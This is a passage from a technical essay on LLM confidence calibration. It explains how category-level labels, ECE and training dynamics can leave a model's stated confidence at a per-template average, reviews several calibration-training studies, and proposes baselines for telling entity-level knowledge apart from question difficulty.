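| Lookup | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Entity | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

For the lookup, each relation's accuracy is 0.3 away from the overall accuracy of 0.5, which gives 0.3² = 0.09. For the entity predictor, the part within capitals is 0.8 × (0.95 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.8)² = 0.09, and the part within birthplaces is also 0.09.

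The lookup would satisfy a common rule of thumb. According to *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), a useful forecast should have a Brier score below its uncertainty term. The lookup's Brier score of 0.16 is well below its uncertainty term of 0.25, and all of the improvement comes from the difference between relations.

The decomposition is exact only when each group contains a single confidence value. Many evaluation scripts use bins ten points wide, and Stephenson and colleagues show that the decomposition then needs two more terms for the variation within each bin. In their example of sea temperature forecasts, leaving out these terms inflated the total by up to 25% when there were few bins.

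The other problem is that the uncertainty term is fixed only while the model's answers stay the same, so Brier scores are hard to compare between models with different accuracy. A model that answered every question wrong with 0% confidence would have a Brier score of zero, which is better than the entity predictor's. Finlay and colleagues keep a separate reward for right answers in their training partly for this reason.

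*Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "grouping loss" for the error that arises when answers with different chances of being right get the same confidence. If the entity predictor gives the true chances, 0.09 of the lookup's Brier score of 0.16 is grouping loss, and no predictor could remove the other 0.07.

In their main example, which uses a single template, they asked the open model Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people and computed its confidence from how consistent its repeated answers were. Confidence matched accuracy closely overall, but when they split the people by nationality, the match was satisfactory for Americans and French people and very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. This confidence varied from person to person, so it was not looked up from the template alone, but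 the example shows that good average calibration can hide large errors within one relation. The grouping loss they measured was small, about 2% of the Brier score. This is a lower bound because it counts only differences between the groups that their method found.

### The best output without the entity

Weather forecasters have long known that good calibration is easy to achieve. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, notes that the long-run frequency of an event is always a reliable forecast of it, though not an informative one. The lookup gives this kind of forecast separately for each relation.

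Among predictors that ignore the entity, it is also the best one. Such a predictor has to give the same confidence p to every question in relation r. By the formula above, its average squared error there is

(p − a_r)² + a_r (1 − a_r)

which is smallest when p = a_r. Each relation has its own p, so the best choice overall is the accuracy of each relation. Choosing the confidence at random doesn't help. If p varies from run to run for reasons unrelated to the entity, its variance adds to the error.

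Bröcker proves more generally that, for any strictly proper score (such as the Brier score or log loss), the best forecast from given information is the probability of the event given that information. If the only information is the relation, this probability is the model's accuracy on that relation. He also shows that adding information never lowers resolution. The split into parts between and within templates is a special case of his result.

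The lowest Brier score a model can get without using the entity is therefore the average of a_r (1 − a_r) over the questions, which is 0.16 in the example. A developer can calculate this score from the model's accuracy on each relation before confidence training starts. The score holds only for the answers used to calculate it, so the developer needs to recalculate it if training changes those answers.

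### Category-level labels make the lookup the exact optimum

A developer teaches the model a lookup most directly by using the average accuracy for each question type as the confidence target, as Lin and colleagues did for arithmetic. Every question about a capital then has a target of 80%, and every question about a birthplace has a target of 20%.

The lookup scores 0 when we measure squared distance from these targets. The constant predictor is 0.3 away on every question, so it scores 0.09. The entity predictor also scores 0.09, because each departure from the relation average now counts as an error. This penalty equals its resolution within templates, and it leaves the best of the three predictors tied with the one that gives every question the same prediction.

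Cross-entropy on the written target also falls to zero if the model learns a lookup from question template to target. The model may still use the entity if what it learned in pretraining affects the numbers it writes, but training it longer or using a larger model would only fit the lookup more closely.

Averaging is harmless when it is over repeated attempts at the same question rather than over different questions. Finlay and colleagues use the success rate on each question as its target, so questions about Gould and an obscure poet get different targets, and a lookup based on the question template can't fit both.

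Wang and colleagues mix this success rate with the outcome of the single attempt:

target = λ q + (1 − λ) z

Here q is the share of right answers over repeated attempts at the question, z is 1 if the current attempt is right and 0 if it is wrong, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. With q = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, the target is 0.95 for a right attempt and 0.45 for a wrong one. Nine in ten attempts are right, so the targets average 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.9, the same as q. Wang and colleagues prove that in general, if the model has to give one confidence for all its attempts at a question, the best value is still its true chance of success on that question.

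### ECE is already perfect at the lookup

A developer could also train on a smooth approximation of ECE. Ordinary ECE doesn't work as a training loss because it sorts answers into bins with hard boundaries, which provides no useful gradient. *Meta-Calibration* (2021) derives a smooth approximation, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes a related one in which each answer belongs partly to several bins, with more weight on the nearer ones.

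Smoothing the bins doesn't remove the problem. The lookup gives every question about capitals the same confidence, so these questions all spread over the soft bins in the same proportions. The same is true of questions about birthplaces. Average confidence and accuracy therefore still agree in every bin, and the loss is at its minimum of zero.

Researchers developed these losses for classifiers and normally combine them with another loss. *ESD* (2023) points out that calibration and accuracy are independent, and that training for both requires adding the calibration loss to the usual log loss. In a classifier, the log loss acts on the same probabilities that serve as confidence, so it also pushes them to distinguish between inputs. This may not happen in a language model that writes its confidence as text. The log loss on the answer trains the words of the answer, and if ECE is the only loss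 on the confidence number that follows, the objective does not favour the entity predictor over the lookup.

ECE probably causes trouble more often during selection, when developers save several versions of a model during training and keep the one with the best validation score. Suppose an early version is the lookup and a later one has learned to use the entity but is slightly too extreme, giving 100%, 15%, 85% and 0% where the entity predictor gives 95%, 20%, 80% and 5%. The later version has an ECE of 0.05 and a Brier score of 0.0725. The lookup has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16, so selection by ECE would keep the lookup even though its Brier score is worse.

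Sampling noise makes the choice between versions worse. On a fresh random sample of 200 questions, chance alone would give each of the three original predictors an ECE of about 0.03, so a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between versions means very little.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports this pattern in real models. It compares three kinds of confidence on the same 842 test questions for models from the open Qwen2.5 family. The first is a verbal label, such as "fairly confident", converted to a probability. The second is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state before it answers. The third is the agreement among ten sampled answers.

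| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal label | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The verbal label has the best ECE but the worst Brier score, and the reverse is true of agreement among samples. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the verbal label's good ECE to its confidence values clustering near the average. Overall accuracy was 28%, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and test, the calibrated verbal confidence never went above 50%.

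This is good evidence that choosing by ECE can favour the less informative signal. It is not evidence of template lookup, because the paper neither fine-tunes the models to state confidence nor reports results by relation. The ten combinations also differ in difficulty, so some of the resolution may come from distinguishing easy tests from hard ones.

### A proper score does not favour the lookup

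The best-founded approach uses a proper scoring rule to score the confidence for each answer against whether that answer was right. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe, and strictly proper if stating any other probability gives a worse expected score.

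The Brier score is strictly proper. If a forecaster states probability p and the true chance of a right answer is q, the expected squared error is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest only at p = q. The absolute error |p − outcome| isn't proper. When the model is right 80% of the time, the expected absolute error is 0.8 − 0.6p, so a forecaster minimizes it by claiming 100%.

Proper scores are now common in confidence training. *ConfTuner* (2025) fine-tunes a model with a version of the Brier score, computed from the probabilities the model assigns to confidence levels from 0 to 100. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) lists reward schemes for language models that use the Brier score or log loss.

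Under a proper score, if the model has usable information about which birthplaces it knows, a well-calibrated confidence that uses this information has a better expected score than the lookup. In the example, the Brier score falls from 0.16 to 0.07. For Gould alone, the lookup's confidence of 20% gives a Brier score of (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, while a confidence of 95% would give 0.0025. If a model trained with a proper score still ends up as a lookup, it lacked usable information or its training was incomplete.

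The entity predictor must be reasonably well calibrated to get a better Brier score than the lookup. Bröcker warns that an unreliable forecast can rank below a less-informed one under a proper score. Suppose a model sorts the 200 questions into the same four groups as the entity predictor but is badly overconfident, giving 100%, 65%, 100% and 50% when the correct probabilities are 95%, 20%, 80% and 5%. Its Brier score is 0.176, slightly worse than the lookup's 0.16, although correcting its four probabilities would lower the score to 0.07. A developer who picks the version with the lowest Brier score could discard the more useful model. Checking resolution separately would prevent that mistake.

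### Why training can stop at the relation average

The model needs very little training to move from the constant predictor to the lookup, because every question about a relation helps set the same number. Once the confidence for birthplaces reaches 20%, the updates from right and wrong answers cancel out, and the model can reduce the loss further only by using something that differs between people.

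A small calculation shows how much is left to gain. Let x be some signal inside the model about the entity, such as how strongly it prefers one city over the others, shifted so that its average is zero within the relation. Let the confidence be

p = a_r + w x

where the weight w starts at 0, which is the lookup. At that point, the slope of the Brier score with respect to w is −2 Cov(x, c), where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and Cov is the covariance within the relation. If the signal is related to correctness at all, the slope isn't zero and training can still improve. With the best w, the Brier score for the relation falls by

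ρ² a_r (1 − a_r)

where ρ is the correlation between the signal and correctness.

The gain is proportional to ρ², so a weak signal improves the score very little at first. In the example, the signal that sorts people into the two groups has ρ = 0.75, and the gain is 0.5625 × 0.16 = 0.09. With ρ = 0.2, the gain would be 0.0064. That is less than the standard error of the lookup's Brier score on 200 validation questions, which is about 0.017, so a developer watching the curve would probably see it flatten and end the run.

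The model may also not have the information. If nothing inside it distinguishes a poet whose birthplace it gets right from one whose birthplace it gets wrong, ρ is 0 for every signal, and the model can do no better than the relation average. Or it may have the information but not yet use it in its written confidence. In the comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, the probe had clearly higher resolution than the verbal label on the same questions, which suggests that the models' internal states held more information about the likely outcome than their stated confidence conveyed. But the probe may have partly picked up on the wording of the questions.

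The training signal about each person is also noisy, because a person usually appears only once under a template. If the model gets an obscure poet's birthplace right, the outcome is 1 whether it knew the answer or guessed. Averaging repeated attempts makes the target much less noisy. If the model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly, the variance is 0.16 for one attempt and 0.0032 for the average of 50, the number that Wang and colleagues use by default.

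Training can still succeed with one question per person if one signal works for all the people, because every question in the relation then helps determine the same weight w.

Zucchet and colleagues consider two explanations for the similar plateau in the models they trained from scratch. The model may be at a saddle point, a flat region where the loss slopes down in only a few directions, or it may need to see the same person several times before it can link the attribute to that person. The second explanation fits the finding that the plateau lasted longer when there were more people. The plateau was also shorter when some people appeared much more often than others. The parallel is only suggestive, because those models were learning facts such as where people were born, while a model fine-tuned for confidence only needs to recognise which facts it has already learned.

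Reinforcement learning has a further obstacle. Wang and colleagues prove that it pushes the model towards a confidence value in proportion to how often the model already produces that value. If the model almost never writes 95% after a birthplace, training will rarely reinforce 95% for Gould, even though it is the right number.

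## What training models to state confidence has produced

The confidence-training experiments below partly show whether real models take the shortcuts that the training labels and the loss allow. They are only indirect evidence about template lookup, because their questions come from arithmetic, mathematics and general knowledge, and none of them compares entities within one template.

### Category-level labels in arithmetic

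Lin and colleagues tested category-level labels. They generated questions for 21 arithmetic tasks, such as addition and rounding, and split the tasks into sub-tasks by the number of digits and the number format. For each sub-task in the training set, they had the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 answer 100 sampled questions and labelled all 100 with its accuracy on that sub-task. They kept GPT-3's answers fixed, so only its stated confidence could change.

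The training set contained about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions. One test set, Multiply-divide, covered other operations. The other, Multi-answer, contained questions with many right answers, such as naming a prime number below 100. The table shows the squared error of the confidence, which is the Brier score multiplied by 100.

| Source of the confidence | Multi-answer | Multiply-divide |
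|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-3, writing a number | 22.0 | 15.5 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3, writing one of five words | 29.0 | 12.7 |
| One constant for every question | 34.1 | 15.3 |
| Regression on surface features | 29.7 | 17.7 |
| GPT-3's probability for its own answer, no fine-tuning | 37.4 | 10.4 |

When it wrote numbers, the fine-tuned model clearly beat the constant on Multi-answer and was slightly worse than the constant on Multiply-divide.

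The gain on Multi-answer is weaker evidence than it seems that GPT-3 can judge individual questions. The constant was chosen for its score on the training questions and was 31 points below GPT-3's accuracy on Multi-answer, which added 0.311², or 9.7 points, to its error. A constant set to the right level would have scored 24.4. Most of GPT-3's 12.1-point lead could therefore have come from higher confidence on the new questions as a group, which were easier. GPT-3's error of 22.0 is still below 24.4, so its confidence must also have separated some right answers from wrong ones, but differences in confidence between easy and hard question types could account for that.

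The confidence values GPT-3 wrote also fit this reading. Lin and colleagues found that it seems to state a value such as 96% only if that value appeared as a label in training. Each label was the average accuracy on a sub-task, so the confidence on a new question was the average for a familiar type of question. But a model that judged each question separately and could only write familiar numbers would show the same pattern.

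### How far the case against surface heuristics reaches

Lin and colleagues considered whether GPT-3 had just learned simple rules, such as giving low confidence to large numbers. They trained a logistic regression to predict the same labels from the number of digits, the operation and the number format. It did worse than the fine-tuned model on both test sets. On Multi-answer, the margin was only 0.7 points in their comparison, where the fine-tuned model's scores match those of the version that states confidence in words. The version that states confidence in numbers beat the regression by 7.7 points.

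This is good evidence against a lookup based on those three features, but much weaker evidence against a lookup based on question type more broadly. The regression was not trained on any questions about prime numbers, so it had no way to learn how hard they are. GPT-3 was pretrained on text about arithmetic and may well have learned that naming a number below 100 is easier than adding two five-digit numbers. It could then have set a sensible confidence for each kind of question without any information about whether its particular answer was right.

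"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" also found that 50 examples in the prompt worked almost as well as fine-tuning. Because so few examples cover a tiny part of the possible questions, the paper treats this as tentative evidence that GPT-3 already had useful features and only needed to learn which ones to report. But here too, the features might only track the difficulty of a question type, which would also be useful for stating confidence.

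The last row of the table shows that the stated confidence was missing some information. On Multiply-divide, the probability GPT-3 assigned to its own answer had an error of 10.4 without fine-tuning, compared with 15.5 for the written numbers. This probability did badly on Multi-answer, where a model has to split its probability among many right answers. The scores pool many sub-tasks, so they don't show how much of the missing information was about individual questions.

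The most direct sign that category-level labels pull a model towards the average is how GPT-3's errors changed during training. GPT-3 fitted the labels more and more closely, but its squared error, measured against whether each training answer was right, levelled off or rose. This is the effect described in the previous section, where training on such labels penalises a model for telling right answers from wrong ones. Lin and colleagues therefore stopped training after about 2,700 examples. The training loss would have kept improving, so anyone who trains on such labels should also track the error on individual answers.

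### Surface cues in older classifiers

In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2024) tested whether language models rely on surface cues. They fine-tuned five older models, including BERT, on eight text-classification tasks and estimated which three words contributed most to each prediction. They counted a prediction as a shortcut if those words were also among the 5% most strongly associated with the predicted label in the data. On AG News, where models sort news stories by topic, all five had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01, yet 92% to 97% of their predictions counted as shortcuts.

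Bihani and Rayz define shortcuts very broadly. Their definition includes "awesome" as a cue for a positive review, which most readers would call good evidence. "President" and "Minister" are also reasonable signs of world news, even if they sometimes mislead. Bihani and Rayz conclude that better-calibrated models rely more on shortcuts, but their figures don't show a consistent link across tasks. On a hate-speech task, the share of shortcuts was about the same as on AG News, while expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.36 and 0.48.

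The AG News result shows that a model can have almost no expected calibration error (ECE) while a few telltale words drive nearly all its predictions. One model classified a story about US relations with "oil-rich Venezuela" as business instead of world news. Confidence in these experiments was the probability of the chosen class rather than a number the model wrote, but ECE has the same limitation in both cases.

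### Confidence that collapses onto a few values

Models trained by reinforcement learning show a different problem. Wang and colleagues studied reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They first sampled ten responses per math problem from three open models that had no confidence training. All three mostly stated a few high confidence values, even for wrong answers, and fewer than 5% of responses gave a confidence below 50%.

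They then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with a method called RLCR. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence, the reward is

reward = z − (c − z)²

In the training run described earlier, ECE fell, AUROC did not rise, and the model used only a few confidence values. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

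AUROC was flat during the training run, but the benchmark results are more favourable. Averaged over eight mathematical benchmarks, AUROC was 0.82 after RLCR, compared with 0.72 for the original model and 0.73 for a model trained only to answer correctly. AUROC was calculated separately for each benchmark before averaging, so differences in difficulty between benchmarks can't explain the gain. RLCR improved discrimination but left the model's confidence too concentrated to follow a large change in difficulty.

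Wang and colleagues trace the concentration to the obstacle mentioned in the previous section, that reinforcement learning rarely reinforces a confidence value the model rarely writes. Their formula shows how large the effect is. Let π_i be the probability that the model writes the value c_i after an answer, u_i the expected reward for that value, and J the average reward over all values, weighted by how often the model writes them. The model computes each π_i from an internal score η_i. They show that

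∂J/∂η_i = π_i (u_i − J)

A small π_i therefore means a small update, however good the value is.

If an answer has a 20% chance of being right and the model can state only 95% or 20% confidence, the expected squared error is 0.72 for 95% and 0.16 for 20%, so 20% is much better. The gradient for 20% is about 0.006 if the model writes it in one response out of 100, and 0.14, about 25 times larger, if it writes it half the time. At the 1% rate, a sample of eight responses to a question would include 20% only about 8% of the time.

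The proof covers a simplified case. The actual training algorithm also divides each reward by the spread of rewards within a group of responses, which could soften the effect. A weight change that makes a stated confidence of 20% more likely for one answer can also make it more likely for similar answers. Still, the result plausibly explains why a good reward can fail to spread out the confidence values, and it is why the method adds a supervised stage with a wide range of confidence targets before reinforcement learning.

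### How much of the improvement is the average

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a similar attempt with a larger model, Qwen3-14B, trained on trivia questions. Over 437 training steps, its mean confidence stayed between 91% and 93%, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. ECE was 0.12 when accuracy was highest and 0.22 when it was lowest, equal in both cases to the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. The runs were only lightly tuned, so better settings might have changed the confidence.

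*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) warns that expected calibration error (ECE) can fall during reinforcement learning just because the model answers more questions correctly. A developer who sees ECE improve should check whether the model's confidence changed or only its accuracy.

A model can also improve its calibration score by moving its average confidence closer to its overall success rate. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports this for a 7-billion-parameter agent, a model that carries out a task in steps. Training with four versions of a calibration reward lowered the agent's mean confidence from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Only 5.7% of its steps succeeded, so much of the improvement in ECE and Brier score came from learning that success was rare.

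In the early steps, the success rate was 20.1%, and the Brier score fell from 0.229 to between 0.137 and 0.157, depending on the reward. An agent that always stated 20.1% would have scored 0.161, so learning the average alone could have produced roughly three-quarters or more of the improvement. The agent also learned more than the average, since AUROC rose by 0.05 to 0.10, but AUROC pools steps from different tasks here and may partly reflect which tasks were harder.

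### Why a few values don't prove a lookup

Collapse onto a few confidence values and template lookup both leave out information about the particular question, but they are different failures. If the RLCR model had been using a lookup that had learned the accuracy of each category, its mean confidence would have fallen with accuracy between the two mathematics benchmarks. Instead, it barely moved. In this respect the model was closer to the constant predictor of the previous section than to the lookup.

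The number of distinct confidence values doesn't show whether a model is answering from the question template. A model with a different confidence for each of 40 relations could produce 40 values regardless of the entity, while one that used only 10% and 90% could assign them based on the information it has about each person. Mean confidence is also a poor guide. It hardly changed in the Qwen3-14B runs, but AUROC stayed between 0.66 and 0.75, well above the 0.5 that a constant confidence would give, so the small differences between answers still carried some information.

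### A training set with almost no low-confidence labels

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether a small model, Google's open Gemma 3 4B, could learn to state confidence from its own success rates. Cacioli pre-registered the design and the criteria for success before collecting the evaluation data. Before training, the model stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of 1,000 TriviaQA test questions, and its stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.554. A probe of the model's internal state reached 0.805 on the same questions, so that state contained information about correctness.

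The training labels came from 2,000 other trivia questions. The procedure had four steps:

1. Sample ten answers to each question and count how many are right.
2. Turn the count into a confidence label, from 5% for none right to 95% for all ten.
3. Keep only the questions where the model's most common answer is right, to avoid training on wrong answers.
4. Fine-tune the model to give that answer followed by the confidence label.

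Cacioli trained a control model in the same way, but shuffled the confidence labels among the questions so that a label carried no information about its question. If the control had improved as much as the model trained on unshuffled labels, the gain would have come from learning the format or from the extra training.

The planned experiment failed. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, close to the control's 0.501. Accuracy fell by 7.6 points, and the model stated near-maximum confidence even more often than before. Under rules set in advance, this result meant the project should stop.

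Cacioli blames the third step, which removed 893 questions and with them almost all the low-confidence labels. The model had answered 963 of the remaining 1,107 questions correctly all ten times, so at least 87% of the labels gave a confidence of 95%. The label audit described earlier would have caught this before training. After fine-tuning on these nearly constant labels, the model wrote nearly constant confidence. It had also written near-maximum confidence before training, so the experiment shows that such labels didn't fix the problem, but not that they created it.

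He then trained on all 2,000 questions, which he had not originally planned to do. AUROC rose to 0.774, while the shuffled control stayed at 0.501. Both models memorised their labels equally well, reaching about the same final training loss, and only their results on the test questions showed that one set of labels was meaningless.

The repaired model wrote almost nothing except 5% and 95%:

| Stated confidence | Test questions | Answers that were right |
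|---|---|---|
| 5% | 494 | 22.3% |
| 95% | 498 | 77.1% |

These two values separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but they are far too extreme. The ECE, calculated from the table, is about 0.18. Always writing 50% would have given an ECE near zero and an AUROC of 0.5, so choosing by ECE would have favored the useless confidence. The two values probably reflect the labels again, since about 85% of the questions had either no right answers or ten, which gave the model few examples in between.

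The shuffled control rules out format learning as the source of the gain, but it can't show that the model used its own knowledge. Shuffling breaks every link between questions and labels, including links that depend only on features visible in the question. If the model learned that questions about obscure people usually have low labels, training on the real labels would reinforce that rule and training on the shuffled ones would not, so the two models would differ exactly as they did. Cacioli acknowledges that the model may have learned surface features of the questions it always or never gets right.

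He also found that the confidence did not rank answers correctly within groups of easy, medium and hard questions. This is weak evidence about template lookup, because he grouped the questions by the model's own success rate. If the model correctly gave 95% confidence to Gould's birthplace and 5% to an obscure poet's, the two questions would be in different groups, and the test would never compare them.

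Training changed the answers as well as the confidence. Accuracy on the test questions dropped by 7.5 points, and the new answers may have been easier to judge. The positive result also comes from one small model and one training run, so it needs replication. But it does show that the success of this training depended on the labels, since the model and the training settings were the same both times.

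### Evidence that training brings out an existing signal

The best results come from Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3-8B to answer factual questions and then state its confidence p. The reward was 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. This equals the RLCR reward, since 1 − (p − 1)² = 2p − p².

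Training reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Always stating 35.8% confidence would have given a Brier score of 0.23, so the model had learned more than its average accuracy. With repeated answers sampled for each question, the correlation between stated confidence and the share of correct answers rose from 0.18 to 0.52.

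Separate results for five question sets show that the improvement wasn't just a matter of recognising the harder ones:

| Question set | Accuracy after training | Mean confidence, right answers | Mean confidence, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 14.4% | 39% | 21% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 28.0% | 70% | 34% |
| HotpotQA | 35.6% | 53% | 29% |
| Natural Questions | 48.2% | 58% | 43% |
| TriviaQA | 68.4% | 55% | 33% |

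Right answers got clearly higher confidence than wrong ones in every question set. If confidence had depended only on the question set, right and wrong answers within a set would have got the same confidence. However, each set contains many kinds of question, and some of the difference could still come from assigning confidence by kind of question.

The confidence also only partly followed difficulty. From these figures, mean confidence works out at about 23% on MuSiQue and 48% on TriviaQA. Accuracy differed by 54 points between the two sets, and confidence by about 24. Confidence followed difficulty more closely here than the RLCR model's did between the two mathematics benchmarks, but it was still pulled towards the middle.

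Guo and colleagues argue that training sharpened a signal that was already in the pretrained model. To test this, they compared the model's internal states before and after training at the point where it writes its confidence. The geometry of these states, meaning which examples lie close together or far apart, barely changed in any layer. In the model's output, training mainly changed the confidence digit and had little effect on the words of its reasoning. They also read off which confidence value the model favoured at each layer. Right and wrong answers both ended at high values before training, but many of the wrong ones ended at low values afterwards.

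This agrees with the previous section's probe results for Gemma and the Qwen2.5 models, which also showed more information inside the model than in its stated confidence. It is strong evidence against the idea that confidence training must produce a lookup because the model contains no better information.

It isn't clear why the same reward worked better here than for Wang and colleagues. The models and training questions were different. One possible reason is that the original Llama model's confidence already varied between attempts at the same question, with a standard deviation of 12 points, so there were different values for reinforcement learning to reinforce. The theory in both papers is consistent with this. Guo and colleagues describe training as a reweighting of responses the model can already produce, which would also explain why it is hard to train a model to give a value it almost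 never writes.

The trained Llama model still used only seven confidence values, but its results show that a handful of values can carry useful information. Qwen2.5-7B, trained with the same method, used eight values, mostly low ones. Its ECE was just 0.039, but its accuracy was only 21.1%, so low confidence was usually appropriate, and the ECE alone doesn't show whether its confidence values were informative.

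The internal measurements also don't show whether the existing signal represents how firmly the model has stored a fact about the person in the question or how hard that kind of question usually is. A pretrained model probably contains both signals, and training could sharpen either one without changing the geometry of its internal states. Only the signal for stored facts would let the model's confidence distinguish Gould from an obscure poet.

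## Measuring how much can be predicted without the entity or the model

A developer can test whether a model's confidence draws on stored facts by comparing it with a baseline that doesn't use them. The baseline gets some or all of each question, but has no access to the fine-tuned model, and predicts which questions the model will answer correctly. If it predicts this as well as the model's own confidence does, that confidence may reflect only how hard the question looks.

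### Four baselines

The strictest baseline gives the same output for every question, such as the model's overall accuracy. The next gives the average accuracy for each template, or the most frequent answer if the test is about answers, which is what a lookup does. A third uses the question with the entity masked, as in "Where was this person born?" The loosest uses a small text encoder, a separate language model that turns the whole question, including the name, into a list of numbers. A classifier uses those numbers to predict whether the fine-tuned model will be right.

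| Baseline | If the model's confidence only matches it | If the model's confidence beats it |
|---|---|---|
| One constant for all questions | It doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones | It carries some information, perhaps only about the relation |
| Average for each template | A template lookup would do as well | It uses something besides the template |
| Question with the entity masked | The name adds nothing useful | The name helps, perhaps only by hinting at fame or origin |
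| Separate encoder, whole question | A reader without access to the model could do as well | It probably contains information from inside the model, unless the encoder is weak |

The second and third baselines are the same for bare templates, because masking the entity leaves only the template. They differ when the question contains other details. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) used questions such as "What year was Thabo Mbeki (politician from South Africa) born?" With the name masked, the question still gives an occupation and a country, and either could help predict whether the model has the date.

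The averages should come from training data, not the test set. On LAMA, the factual recall test described earlier, always giving the most common answer for each relation scores 22.0% if you pick the answers from LAMA itself and 17.3% if you pick them from separate training data. The 22.0% is useful as an upper limit on what a lookup could score, but the 17.3% is the fairer baseline.

### Early evidence from factual probing

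Two studies from 2021 developed the first three baselines. Both tested BERT, which is small and old by today's standards, and examined its answers, not any stated confidence.

Cao and colleagues masked the subject of each query, so that BERT had to predict a birthplace, for example, without the person's name. They compared the distribution of its answers with the distribution when the subjects were present. The correlation between the two was above 0.6 in more than half of the relations. They used the balanced test set described earlier, so correct answers alone could not have produced this pattern.

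The correlation compares overall distributions of answers, though, so the subject could still have affected individual answers. The best possible lookup would get only 1.7% of the balanced set right, well below BERT's 16.5%, so BERT was still using the subject some of the time.

Masking is harder to interpret with a modern chat model than with BERT, which was trained on text with blanks in it. A chat model may process a missing name as an error and become less confident for that reason, so a change in its output after masking doesn't prove that it normally uses the entity well.

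Cao and colleagues also explained why some wordings score better than others. On questions about where people worked, BERT got 11.0% right with the natural template "x used to work in y" and 40.3% with "x was born in y". The second template expresses the wrong relation, but with the name removed, BERT's guesses from it were much closer to the most common answers in LAMA. A developer who picks the most accurate template may therefore pick the one whose guesses without a name best match the common answers.

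Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, found that a method can learn from its training examples even when they include none of the test facts. Many people had assumed it couldn't, since knowing where Dante was born doesn't help predict where John Donne was. Always giving the most frequent answer for each relation got 17.3% of LAMA right, and a simple classifier that also used the words in the subject's name got 24.6%. The classifier learned, for example, that anything with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA. On the membership relation, its accuracy was 59.6%, against 2.2% for the most frequent answer.

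They then tested two methods that use training data to search for the best prompt. AutoPrompt searches for words, and OptiPrompt adjusts the numerical vectors that stand in for words. As a control, they ran both on a copy of BERT with random weights. This copy has no stored facts, so any correct answer must come from the training data. AutoPrompt got nothing right, but OptiPrompt got some answers right, mostly by predicting the most common one. Fine-tuning the random network produced even more correct answers.

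Some of AutoPrompt's prompts made the pretrained BERT give the same answer for every entity. For example, one prompt for the relation "position held" produced "bishop" for every person in the test. OptiPrompt was more accurate overall, but it placed Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica, which was the correct answer to 72% of the questions about continents.

These results don't show that a modern fine-tuned model behaves the same way. Kazemi and colleagues, whose T5 experiments appear earlier, followed up both studies with fine-tuning and found more mixed results. The controls are still useful because they measure how much a model can learn from the training data alone. A developer is unlikely to train a large model from random weights just for comparison, but a small text encoder can serve a similar purpose with little compute.

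### Predicting correctness with a small encoder

Seo and colleagues call their version of the fourth baseline the Approximate Question-side Effect, or AQE. They wanted to know how much of a probe's success comes from the question and how much from the model it reads. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask LLaMA-3-8B a set of factual questions and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Train a small neural network, the probe, to predict these marks from the model's hidden state just before it answers.
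3. Train a network of the same design to predict the same marks from a sentence encoder's representation of the question. The encoder, sBERT, has only 22.7 million parameters and no access to LLaMA.
4. Subtract the second score from the first.

The second score is the AQE, and Seo and colleagues treat the difference as the contribution of the model's own information:

model-side contribution ≈ A(hidden state) − A(encoder)

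Here A is the AUROC as a percentage, so 50 means no discrimination. The results are clearest for ParaRel, where each domain is effectively a relation.

| Relations in training and test | Encoder (AQE) | Probe of the model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 82.61 | 88.76 | 6.15 |
| Different | 57.55 | 70.34 | 12.79 |

When the relations were the same, the encoder achieved 84% of the probe's gain over chance without access to the model. Reporting only the probe's score of 88.76 would therefore make the probe look far more informative about LLaMA than it was. Results were similar for the 70-billion-parameter model, where the encoder scored 85.98 and the probe scored 89.88.

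For the second row, Seo and colleagues trained on 15 relations and tested on 16 others. The encoder then lost most of its advantage over chance, which suggests that much of its earlier success came from learning which relations were hard. The paper has no baseline that uses only the relation, so the exact share is unknown. A developer can easily add one by computing the average accuracy for each template.

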